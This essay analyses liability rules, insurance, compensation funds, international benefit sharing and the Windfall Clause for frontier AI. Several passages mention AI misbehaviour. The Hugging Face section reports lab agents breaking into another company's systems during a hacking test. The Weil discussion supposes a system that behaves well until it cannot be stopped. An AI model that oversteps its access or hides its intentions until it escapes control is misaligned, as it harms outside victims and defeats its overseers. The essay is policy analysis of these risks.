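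Her claim also depends on whether there is a safer way to help her. Endörfer discusses the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. A lab that cites dying patients to justify the risk should therefore explain why it can't help them with a specialised medical system that has no realistic chance of killing everyone.

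## Deciding who pays when harm occurs

Suppose a lab's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, shuts down a hospital's network and causes $100 million of harm. The hospital and its patients bear the loss unless a rule makes someone else pay. Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, can make the lab pay. Legislators can also require insurers, the whole industry or taxpayers to pay.

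| Rule | Who pays first | Who ends up paying | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The lab if the victim proves carelessness, otherwise the victim | Often the victim | Doesn't punish labs for accidents they couldn't sensibly prevent |
| Strict liability | The lab, careful or not | Shareholders, and users through higher prices | Makes the lab count all the harm it can pay for |
| Cap with a public backstop | The lab up to the cap, then the state | Taxpayers, or victims if the state refuses | Keeps a useful industry in business |
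| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The lab and its users through premiums, and victims above the policy limit | Provides money even if the lab is bankrupt |
| Compensation fund | The fund | Whoever pays the levy, usually all labs and their users | Pays quickly without a trial |

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If a safety check costing $2 million would have cut the chance of the hospital accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would have prevented 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million of expected harm, so the lab was careless to skip it. If the check would have cost $6 million, skipping it was reasonable and the hospital gets nothing.

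The hospital has to identify the missing precaution and prove that it would have worked. Most of the evidence is in the lab's records, and even the lab may not know why its system acted as it did. A lab that runs the check also pays nothing if an accident happens anyway, so it can ignore the remaining 1 per cent chance of an accident, which is $1 million of expected harm, when it decides whether to release the system.

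Strict liability makes the lab pay even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil puts frontier AI in the same class as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Fletcher's argument that people who impose one-sided risks should pay for the injuries also supports strict liability.

Courts would still have to decide what caused the harm, since a criminal may have directed the agent and the hospital may have ignored security updates for two years. The lab will also pass some of the cost on to its subscribers, though $100 million spread over 100 million subscribers is only $1 each, and they benefit from the system. A developer that gives its model away can't spread the cost this way because it has no subscribers.

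Strict liability is the better default for harm to outsiders, who can neither inspect the system nor refuse the risk. A negligence standard is easier to defend between a lab and a large business customer, because the customer can negotiate terms and controls how its staff use the system.

### When the harm is larger than the lab

Neither rule works well if the lab can't pay. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if a court can order them to pay more than they have. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm:

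- Expected harm: 0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion.
- Expected liability, at most: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

The lab's expected liability is at most 1 per cent of the harm it should expect to cause. If it considered only that liability, it would not spend $50 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 trillion of expected harm. A safeguard that halved the damage to $50 trillion would prevent $500 billion of expected harm but save the lab nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. Weil makes the same point in the magazine Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

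Individuals can go bankrupt too, but few can endanger millions of people. Company law also limits owners' losses, so if a founder had made $10 billion by selling shares before an accident, victims generally couldn't claim that money.

### Charging for the catastrophe before it happens

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish especially bad conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to charge AI labs for taking catastrophic risks. A court would award them when a lab causes an accident that it can pay for and that is related to such a risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for labs to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

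A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the lab worth $1 trillion has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab's expected liability is only $0.1 billion, which leaves $9.9 billion uncovered. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the same weakness will first cause a smaller accident, like the one at the hospital. The punitive charge should then be

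$9.9 billion ÷ 0.10 = $99 billion.

The lab can pay that, and the prospect gives it a reason to spend up to about $10 billion on fixing the weakness now.

The method fails if the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. The uncovered harm would then be $990 billion and the charge $9.9 trillion, nearly ten times what the lab is worth. The lab could afford the charge only if a smaller accident were at least 99 per cent certain. Weil's framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it for a talk, also requires labs to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. If no insurer would cover a model, the lab would have to stop.

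Weil accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for risks that are too large to insure and unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. If an AI system behaved well until nobody could stop it, for example, courts would have no earlier harm to act on. Weil also accepts that courts can't sensibly hold a leading lab responsible for what its rivals do, even if its progress makes them hurry.

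Labs might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a lab could train its agents to stay away from hospitals and leave them just as hard to control. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the damages to depend heavily on how far measures that reduce the small risk also reduce the large one. The damages should be high if measures that cut the small risk by 10 per cent also cut the large one by 10 per cent, and much lower if they cut the large one by only 1 per cent. This is sensible in principle, but a court would need measurements that are very hard to make for an event that has never happened. Moving from the forecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction to the 5 per cent in the survey of AI researchers would also multiply the damages by about 13.

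Existing American law is another obstacle because, as Weil explains in the post, it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the hospital's $100 million, punitive damages would be $900 million, less than 1 per cent of the $99 billion charge.

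The $99 billion charge reflects a danger to everyone, so it would be odd to give it all to one hospital. A legislature could send it to a public fund instead. Several American states already take a share of some punitive awards.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that labs create risks for other people. His argument is the stronger one for accidents that a court can trace to a lab and the lab can pay for. But a regulator has to be able to stop a project that could, without warning, cause a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the lab.

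### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often accidents will happen and how much each will cost. If a hospital accident costs $100 million and happens once every five years, the average loss is $20 million a year, and the premium is that amount plus the insurer's own costs and profit. An insurer can also demand safety checks and charge careless labs more.

Insurers often can't list what might go wrong with frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with assessing a new drug, when doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. The paper suggests learning from the US terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. One team would write detailed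 AI disaster scenarios, and insurers working separately would estimate the probability and cost of each. This should produce more careful guesses, but relying on them could still bankrupt an insurer. Compulsory insurance might therefore cover the first $10 billion of harm, but nobody could credibly insure $100 trillion.

A compensation fund pays victims without making them prove carelessness. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A charge of $1 a month on 100 million AI subscriptions would raise $1.2 billion a year. But if every lab pays the same rate, the careful ones subsidise the careless, so the fund should be able to recover its money from a lab that was at fault.

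The fund should also avoid holding the labs' own shares. Anthropic's promised 5 per cent could be worth very little after a disaster at Anthropic, just when victims needed the money.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power has combined compulsory insurance, an industry pool and a cap since the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these layers as of July 2025:

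| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | about $750 million |
| Above the cap | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

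The second layer is money that reactor owners have to pay after an accident, split equally per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the first layer would cover $500 million and the owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. If it did $100 billion, all the layers together would cover about $16.3 billion. Victims would bear the other $83.7 billion unless Congress helped them, which it has promised only to consider.

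The system worked fairly well after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. But the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, and the accident was too small to show much about how the pool would handle a disaster.

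Sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch each other's safety. But the owner of the damaged reactor pays no more into the second layer than any other owner, though it may lose the reactor. The commission says the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. The cap did this partly by leaving the largest losses to people who don't receive the owners' profits.

A pool of AI labs would be much smaller. Five labs paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. They could raise $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, but even $1 trillion from each would cover only 5 per cent of a $100 trillion catastrophe. A disaster at one lab would probably also reduce the value of the others just when they had to pay. The layered design therefore suits AI accidents that cost up to tens of billions of dollars. Above that, a government that caps liability is choosing to leave the risk with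 the public, and it should charge the labs for the cap.

### What the law now provides

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mainly applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028 they have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Each later violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

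Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the money goes into a fund that the attorney general runs. The law gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, so the hospital could still bring a negligence case. The legal blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that New York's frontier AI law also rules out private suits over violations, while California's does not expressly ban them. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), proposed rules for suing developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

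An early version of California's SB 813 would have helped labs in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that if an approved private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The state has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verification organisations, which labs don't have to use. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 this companion law requires auditors to register before conducting audits related to compliance with state law, and bars them from auditing a company if they have an interest that would compromise their independence. The two laws may give courts better evidence, but neither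 creates a source of money for victims.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine can be large, up to $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in revenue, but it doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed.

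The Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier for victims to sue. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the provider's fault caused the harm. This would have helped with the hospital's main difficulty under negligence. The Commission expected no agreement among governments. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* confirms.

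A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software and AI, will give Europeans some protection. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains, and people can claim for psychological harm as well as damage to property. Victims must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in some cases. The directive covers only losses suffered by people, so a company whose network was damaged would need another legal basis for its claim.

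### An accident with a real victim

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, OpenAI gave METR free use of its models for the work, worth about $400,000. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

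OpenAI's credits helped pay for the investigation, which is useful to everyone, but they don't cover the time Hugging Face's own staff spent dealing with the attack. They also made the investigation partly dependent on the company being investigated. An industry levy could pay for such work without that conflict of interest.

Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless in containing its agents, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that the agents caused the loss. Weil's proposal is also meant for this kind of accident, because the lab can afford to compensate the victim and the accident may be related to a larger risk of losing control. A court would still have to decide how closely the accident is related to that risk.

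If AI agents entered a government health portal, taxpayers would pay first for the investigation and repairs. Patients might find it very hard to prove how much the exposure of their records had harmed them.

### Signs that the public has the risk and the lab has the profit

Several details in a proposal can reveal that it moves losses to the public and leaves the gains where they are:

- The cap stays the same while the lab grows. A $10 billion cap is a tenth of the value of a lab worth $100 billion, but about 0.6 per cent of one worth $1.6 trillion.
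- The government guarantees the largest losses for nothing. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $500 billion, the guarantee costs taxpayers $5 billion a year on average. The lab should pay a premium of about that size or give the public something of equal value.
- A safety certificate protects the lab from lawsuits, and the lab chooses and pays whoever issues it.
- Victims may sue but can't see the lab's test results and records.
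- A subsidiary with little money runs the dangerous system, while its parent company collects the revenue.
- The lab's contracts make a customer such as the hospital pay for any harm to patients, even if the fault was in the model.
- Penalties go to the state, and no insurance or fund pays the people who were hurt.

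## Dividing benefits and risks between states

Lawsuits, levies and compulsory insurance all require a government with power over the frontier lab, and few governments have it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) places frontier labs mainly in the United States and China, and describes companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as trying to catch up. Most other states depend on what the host states agree to do.

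Suppose a country of 50 million people exports copper and cobalt for data centres, and 100,000 of its people label pictures and rate chatbots' answers online for foreign labs. The average income is $1,500 a year, and the government is poor but decent. Foreign companies pay the market price for everything they buy. The country has no lab of its own, but if an AI system escaped human control, people there would die just as people in California would. The main theories of international justice disagree about what the states that host the labs owe this country.

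### Whether justice stops at the border

Rawls would give the mining country rather little. In *The Law of Peoples*, he imagines representatives of different peoples making an agreement without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he thought they would agree to keep treaties, respect each other's independence, honour human rights and help peoples who can't yet sustain a decent government. They wouldn't adopt the difference principle, because he thought each people needs only enough to run its own institutions well.

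Richer peoples would therefore have to help the mining country only until it could run its own courts and schools, perhaps more with training and advice than with money. After that they would owe it nothing, even if their incomes rose to a hundred times its own. Rawls believed that a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and that making one people pay for another's decisions about saving or education would fail to respect either of them. He also thought that no international institutions shape people's lives in the way a state's own laws do.

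Rawls's point about decisions fits AI badly, because thrift and good schools would not have paid for the computing that a frontier lab needs. But his view is less lenient towards host states than it seems. He opposed inequality between peoples if it stopped them from dealing with each other as equals, so he would have objected if control of AI let one or two states dictate every treaty.

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, went further in 2005, arguing that claims of justice exist only among people who live under a common sovereign. A state forces its citizens to obey laws on property and tax, and does so in their name, so they can demand that it justify the inequalities those laws produce. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) summarises his position as holding that human rights apply to everyone, but economic and social rights apply only within states. Americans and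 the miners share no government, so on this view the miners have no claim of justice to a share of AI profits. Other people still have a humanitarian duty to protect them from starvation and murder.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that some international bodies make rules nobody can realistically escape. A country can leave the World Trade Organization, but it would risk losing access to world markets. Chip controls are similar, because the mining country has to live with an American decision about who may buy advanced chips. Nagel can answer that nobody makes that decision in the miners' name. But then a powerful state could owe foreigners less by never claiming to act in their name, which is an odd result.

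Andrea Sangiovanni, a political philosopher, bases equality on reciprocity instead of force. People in a country pay taxes and obey laws, which maintains a state that protects them from attack and secures their property. They owe each other equal treatment in return. The miners don't maintain the American police or courts, so they can't claim equal shares with Americans. Across borders, the duty covers only the public goods that the international system produces. If the mining country joined a treaty to control dangerous AI and accepted inspections, it would help produce such a good and could claim fair terms in return.

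One objection is that poor states often can't provide security or stable property rights without a favourable international system, so it's hard to separate what a state provides from what the system provides. A weaker objection is that data workers already contribute to the American state, since its courts and welfare offices may use models they helped to train. It is weaker because it would also make a foreign factory that sews police uniforms a partner in the American state.

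Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Rawls thought that birth into a rich family couldn't by itself justify an advantage, and they saw no reason to treat birth in a rich country differently. Beitz argued in 1979 that trade and investment already make the world a single scheme of cooperation, so the veil of ignorance should hide people's nationality too. The parties would then apply the difference principle to everyone, and host states would have to justify their wealth to the worst-off people in the world.

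Brian Barry doubted that trade could support such a strong conclusion. People have traded pots and weapons since prehistoric times, he pointed out, and the spice trade didn't unite East and West in one cooperative enterprise. His objection is good against an argument from trade alone, but weaker against one based on patents, investment treaties and chip controls, which leave the mining country less choice than a spice merchant had.

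In later work, Pogge argued that rich states actively harm the poor. International law lets any group that controls a territory sell its minerals and borrow in the country's name, however the group came to power. If soldiers seized the mines, foreign companies could lawfully buy copper from them, and the money would help the soldiers stay in power. If Pogge is right, host states would have to stop upholding such rules, not just give more aid. Even Nozick would have to take a charge of harm seriously. Most of Pogge's critics agree that world poverty is unjust, but they question whether international rules cause it and whether changing them would greatly reduce it.

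*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* tries to avoid choosing between these accounts. Its argument from global economic institutions is that the world economy needs principles of justice because people cooperate in it on a huge scale, treaties and sanctions force them to follow its rules, and it profoundly affects people who never chose to take part. Theorists disagree about whether such an economy must benefit the worst-off as much as possible or only bring everyone up to a decent minimum. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present economy fails by either standard, since hunger affects 650 million people and 150 million children have stunted growth.

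The claim that labs should respond to unjust trade rules is easier to dispute, because the obvious remedy is to change the rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply, as they do about human rights, that labs should step in when governments fail, and add that labs benefit from the unjust system. This is a reasonable stopgap, but miners would be worse off with a free chatbot than with a fair price for their copper.

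| Position | What the mining country can claim | When the claim ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Help with building decent institutions | When it can run them itself |
| Nagel | Humanitarian aid | When its people are out of severe danger |
| Sangiovanni | Fair terms for public goods it helps the international system produce | When it has received a fair return |
| Beitz | World economic rules that do the most for the worst-off | Never, while the world economy lasts |
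| Pogge's later work | An end to rules that harm its poor | When the rules no longer harm them |
| Global economic institutions | A material benefit from AI | Not while the world economy stays unjust |

Barry was right that selling copper doesn't entitle anyone to an equal share of the buyer's wealth. But the people who mine the copper can't opt out of the chip rules or AI's risks, and people who have to live under rules can fairly ask that the rules benefit them too. This supports giving them a decent minimum and some share of the gains, though not the degree of equality that Rawls wanted within a country.

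The theories disagree much less about risks than about benefits. Nagel's humanitarian duties include protecting strangers from violent death, and Rawls's peoples must honour human rights. A host state that let its labs put the miners' lives at risk couldn't excuse itself by saying that justice applies only within its borders. Host states can therefore agree to protect foreigners as carefully as their own citizens before settling who should get the profits.

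### What a host state can share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a host state or its labs could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

Resources include chips, cloud computing, data, trained engineers and knowledge of how to train a model. They could help the mining country build systems for languages and crops that foreign labs neglect. But each is of little use without the others. In *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI*, a podcast by Frazier, Manning and Patja (2024), Kevin Frazier asks whether sending chips to Uruguay would make the technical talent appear there. Engineers can also leave the country. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

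Access is cheaper to provide because the labs have already built the systems, but price can still be an obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is 16 per cent of the average income in the mining country. Free versions and falling prices reduce the problem, but only for people with an internet connection. According to one study in sub-Saharan Africa, 47 per cent of city residents were online, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents.

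Money is the most flexible of the three, since a family or government can spend it on whatever it needs most, but deciding who receives it is difficult. If a fund divided $10 billion equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about $52 million. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would receive about $5,000 per person, and India less than four cents. If the fund divided the money equally among people instead, everyone would get about $1.20, and Tuvalu's whole share would be some $12,000. Dividing by population seems fairer for payments, but giving each state an equal vote makes more sense for a treaty, because a small country would otherwise have almost no influence.

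Paying a government may enrich corrupt officials. Paying its citizens directly bypasses them, but if the sums are large, foreigners decide how the country spends much of its income.

### Why host states share, and what they hold back

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is to speed up growth and reduce poverty. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is to advance the interests of host states, by winning allies and customers or by persuading other countries to accept safety rules.

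These motives often lead to different policies. A subsidy that the mining country can spend only on one American company's cloud service may help local businesses grow and win the United States an ally, but it also makes the country more dependent. A grant to train local engineers does more for the country's self-determination but may create a competitor.

The motive also affects how long the help lasts, because a host that wants to keep its rival out of a market has little reason to continue once the rival gives up. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI. In 2024 the United States announced $100 million to widen access and build skills in developing countries. China made "shared benefits" one of the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023.

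Deliberate sharing between states might be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits of AI anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models, and access to a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reason not to subsidise what people can already get, but wider access doesn't help a clinic without electricity or give anyone a share of the profits.

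### How sharing can spread the danger

A model that can help doctors design treatments may also help terrorists make poison. If a lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and nobody can withdraw it. Sharing chips carries a different risk, because having more developers at the frontier may increase the pressure to skip safety tests. People in poorer countries could suffer most from a resulting disaster because their governments have less money to respond.

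Host states can reduce these risks by keeping control of the technology they share. They can offer access to models over the internet without releasing the weights, or rent out computing power and check that nobody uses it to train a dangerous model. But this control also makes recipients dependent on the host. A host that can cut off a cloud account within an hour to stop a terrorist can use the same power to punish a government for how it votes at the United Nations.

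Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with internet connections and with narrow tools for farming, health care and public services. These carry less risk than general-purpose systems and can be shared before the parties settle every dispute. The mining country could benefit more from a good crop-disease detector than from a computing centre it can't staff.

Sharing can also affect whether states race to develop AI. If a state that is behind expects substantial income from other countries' AI, it loses less by staying out of the race. If it receives advanced technology instead, it may catch up enough to think it can win. Some models of AI competition predict this effect. That is a reason to offer a possible rival money or finished services before chips and training methods.

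### Paying for restraint

Host states could make benefits conditional on accepting safety rules. Suppose a state is considering a frontier programme that would cost $25 billion and have a 10 per cent chance of producing a gain worth $400 billion. Its expected profit is

0.10 × $400 billion − $25 billion = $15 billion.

Suppose the programme would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. If the state would bear 1 per cent of this harm, its expected gain falls by $1 billion to $14 billion, while everyone else bears $99 billion. The state should therefore refuse any offer below $14 billion, and the rest of the world would gain by paying anything up to $99 billion.

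The mining country can't build a frontier system, so nobody would pay it to hold back. Other states might pay the dangerous state $50 billion and the miners nothing, although the miners are poorer and endanger nobody. Such payments could even encourage governments to start programmes they never meant to finish. Such a deal can still be worth making, because it protects the miners as well. But it is based on mutual advantage, and any duty to the miners would have to be met by a separate payment that doesn't depend on what they could threaten to do.

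### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The usual precedent comes from nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing its peaceful uses in his Atoms for Peace speech. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made a similar exchange law. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty allowed five states that had already tested weapons to keep them for the time being.

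The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a fairly good record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. It is less clear how much of this restraint came from sharing civilian nuclear technology. West Germany and Japan also had American military protection, which may have mattered more to them than help with reactors.

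Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. India and North Korea show how this exchange can fail. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India never joined the treaty, yet in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to let it buy civilian equipment, giving it many of the benefits of membership while it kept its weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

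The nuclear powers have also been slow to disarm. They still have roughly 12,000 warheads between them. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Dennis and colleagues use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning that restrictions which make everyone safer can also create lasting inequality. A similar AI treaty would need to restrict host states too, for example by holding American and Chinese labs to the same limits on dangerous training as everyone else.

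Another weakness of the comparison is that inspectors can count fuel rods and a nuclear power station isn't itself a bomb, while the same general-purpose model file may be both the useful system and the dangerous one. An AI treaty could therefore promise services more safely than the technology behind them.

### The United Nations, export controls and the two largest hosts

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. Labs and host states could both pay into it, and it might command more trust than schemes controlled by individual donors. But it would need a rule for who pays how much. Rich countries have for decades had a target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. A fund that relied on yearly pledges would probably have the same problem.

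The UN General Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It gives countries without AI labs a place to speak, though it can't bind the countries that have them. Dennis and colleagues think such a forum could work out the terms of sharing, but warn that the UN often moves too slowly for AI.

Export controls, by contrast, limit other states' access to frontier AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have limited chip sales to many other countries and put conditions on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China if the US government received 25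 per cent of the proceeds. As Sam Manning says in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, countries with a technological lead want to keep it, and sharing chips or models conflicts with that aim.

Agreements between the United States and China matter most for reducing the danger, because those two countries can restrain most of the leading labs. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The miners benefit from an agreement like that without taking part in the negotiations. They would need to take part if the two governments were deciding how much risk to accept, because most of the profits would go to Americans and Chinese.

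### Testing an offer to the mining country

Suppose an American lab, with its government's support, offers another country's schools and clinics free use of its best models for ten years. In return, the country must sell its minerals only to American companies and must not train competing models. The access would cost $200 million a year at list price, so the lab can truthfully announce benefits worth $2 billion.

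Free open models could already do much of the work, which reduces the real benefit to perhaps $80 million a year. The exclusive contract costs the mines $100 million a year because other buyers would have paid more. The country would lose $20 million a year by accepting, not counting the value of models it might have trained itself. On those figures, an extra $50 million a year in cash would leave it $30 million a year ahead.

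The starting point for measuring gains also needs checking. Dennis and colleagues warn that host states could introduce new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease them in exchange for concessions. If the United States had blocked the open models a month earlier, the lab's offer would look like a gain of $200 million a year, although $120 million of that would only replace what the receiving country had lost.

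A price that is fair at the start may not stay fair. By the sixth year, the clinics may have shut their old systems, so that replacing the American models would cost $500 million. The host could then demand diplomatic support or cheaper copper, and the government might give in to avoid that expense. A long notice period, a second supplier and a right to keep using the last version of the model would weaken the host's bargaining position.

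Even a generous and reliable offer can leave the country without a say. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit from a technology as separate from any right to decide how it is governed, so a scheme could satisfy the claim and ignore the right. A UN report looked at seven recent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with 9 per cent of the world's population, took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. If the mining country is among the 118, its clinics may have excellent software while its government learns from the news that a lab has started a dangerous training run. A larger subsidy would not correct that; the host states would have to give the country access to safety findings and a vote on the limits.

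## Choosing an instrument for sharing the gains with the public

Even a country with frontier labs of its own needs some way to collect the public's share and pay it out. A politician could describe a promise, a tax or a block of shares as "10 per cent for the public", but each would bring different sums to different people. Five questions help to compare them:

- Who receives the money?
- When does payment start?
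- Can the company avoid it?
- What does it do to investment?
- Does it give the public a say in what the company does, as well as money?

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if they ever earn a windfall, defined as a year's profit that reaches roughly 1 per cent of world output. They thought such profits unlikely, but wanted a plan in case AI made a few firms that rich while leaving many people unable to find work.

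The amount a firm owes depends on its pre-tax profit as a percentage of world output. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of this slice the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | The first $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
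| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | More than $12 trillion | 50% |

A lab whose profit equalled 2 per cent of world output would earn $2.4 trillion and owe

1% × $1,080 billion + 20% × $1,200 billion = $250.8 billion.

That is about 10 per cent of its profit, or $31 for each person in the world.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would owe anything today, since both are making operating losses. Even with no costs, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter revenue rate, well below the $120 billion at which payment starts. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported an after-tax profit of about $132 billion for 2025. If it signed, it would owe at least 1 per cent of the $12 billion above the $120 billion threshold, or $120 million. A company that earned $1.2 trillion would owe only $10.8 billion, or 0.9 per cent of its profit.

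The low payments at the start are deliberate. American company directors must act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this duty allows them to sign because the promise has a low expected cost and earns goodwill. If a lab has a 1 per cent chance of owing $250.8 billion, the expected cost is about $2.5 billion. That cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so it is easier to sign while nobody knows which lab will win.

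A lab can avoid the windfall clause most easily by not signing it. A lab that has signed could try to move profits into a subsidiary, which O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent by counting the whole group's profits together. They also set the brackets so that the total owed never jumps, because a jump would give a firm a strong reason to keep its profits just below that point. A lab could still reduce its profits by spending money on unnecessary projects. Basing the obligation on the company's market value would make this harder, but a lab might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

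The 20 per cent rate would discourage some investment. Suppose a project returns 12 per cent before tax, investors require 8 per cent, and corporate tax is 21 per cent. Without the clause, the project returns about 9.5 per cent after tax, so it goes ahead. If the lab also gives away a fifth of the profit and deducts the gift from its taxable income, the return falls to about 7.6 per cent and the lab drops the project. O'Keefe and colleagues reply, correctly, that a firm this profitable could still invest huge sums, but it would still drop projects like this one.

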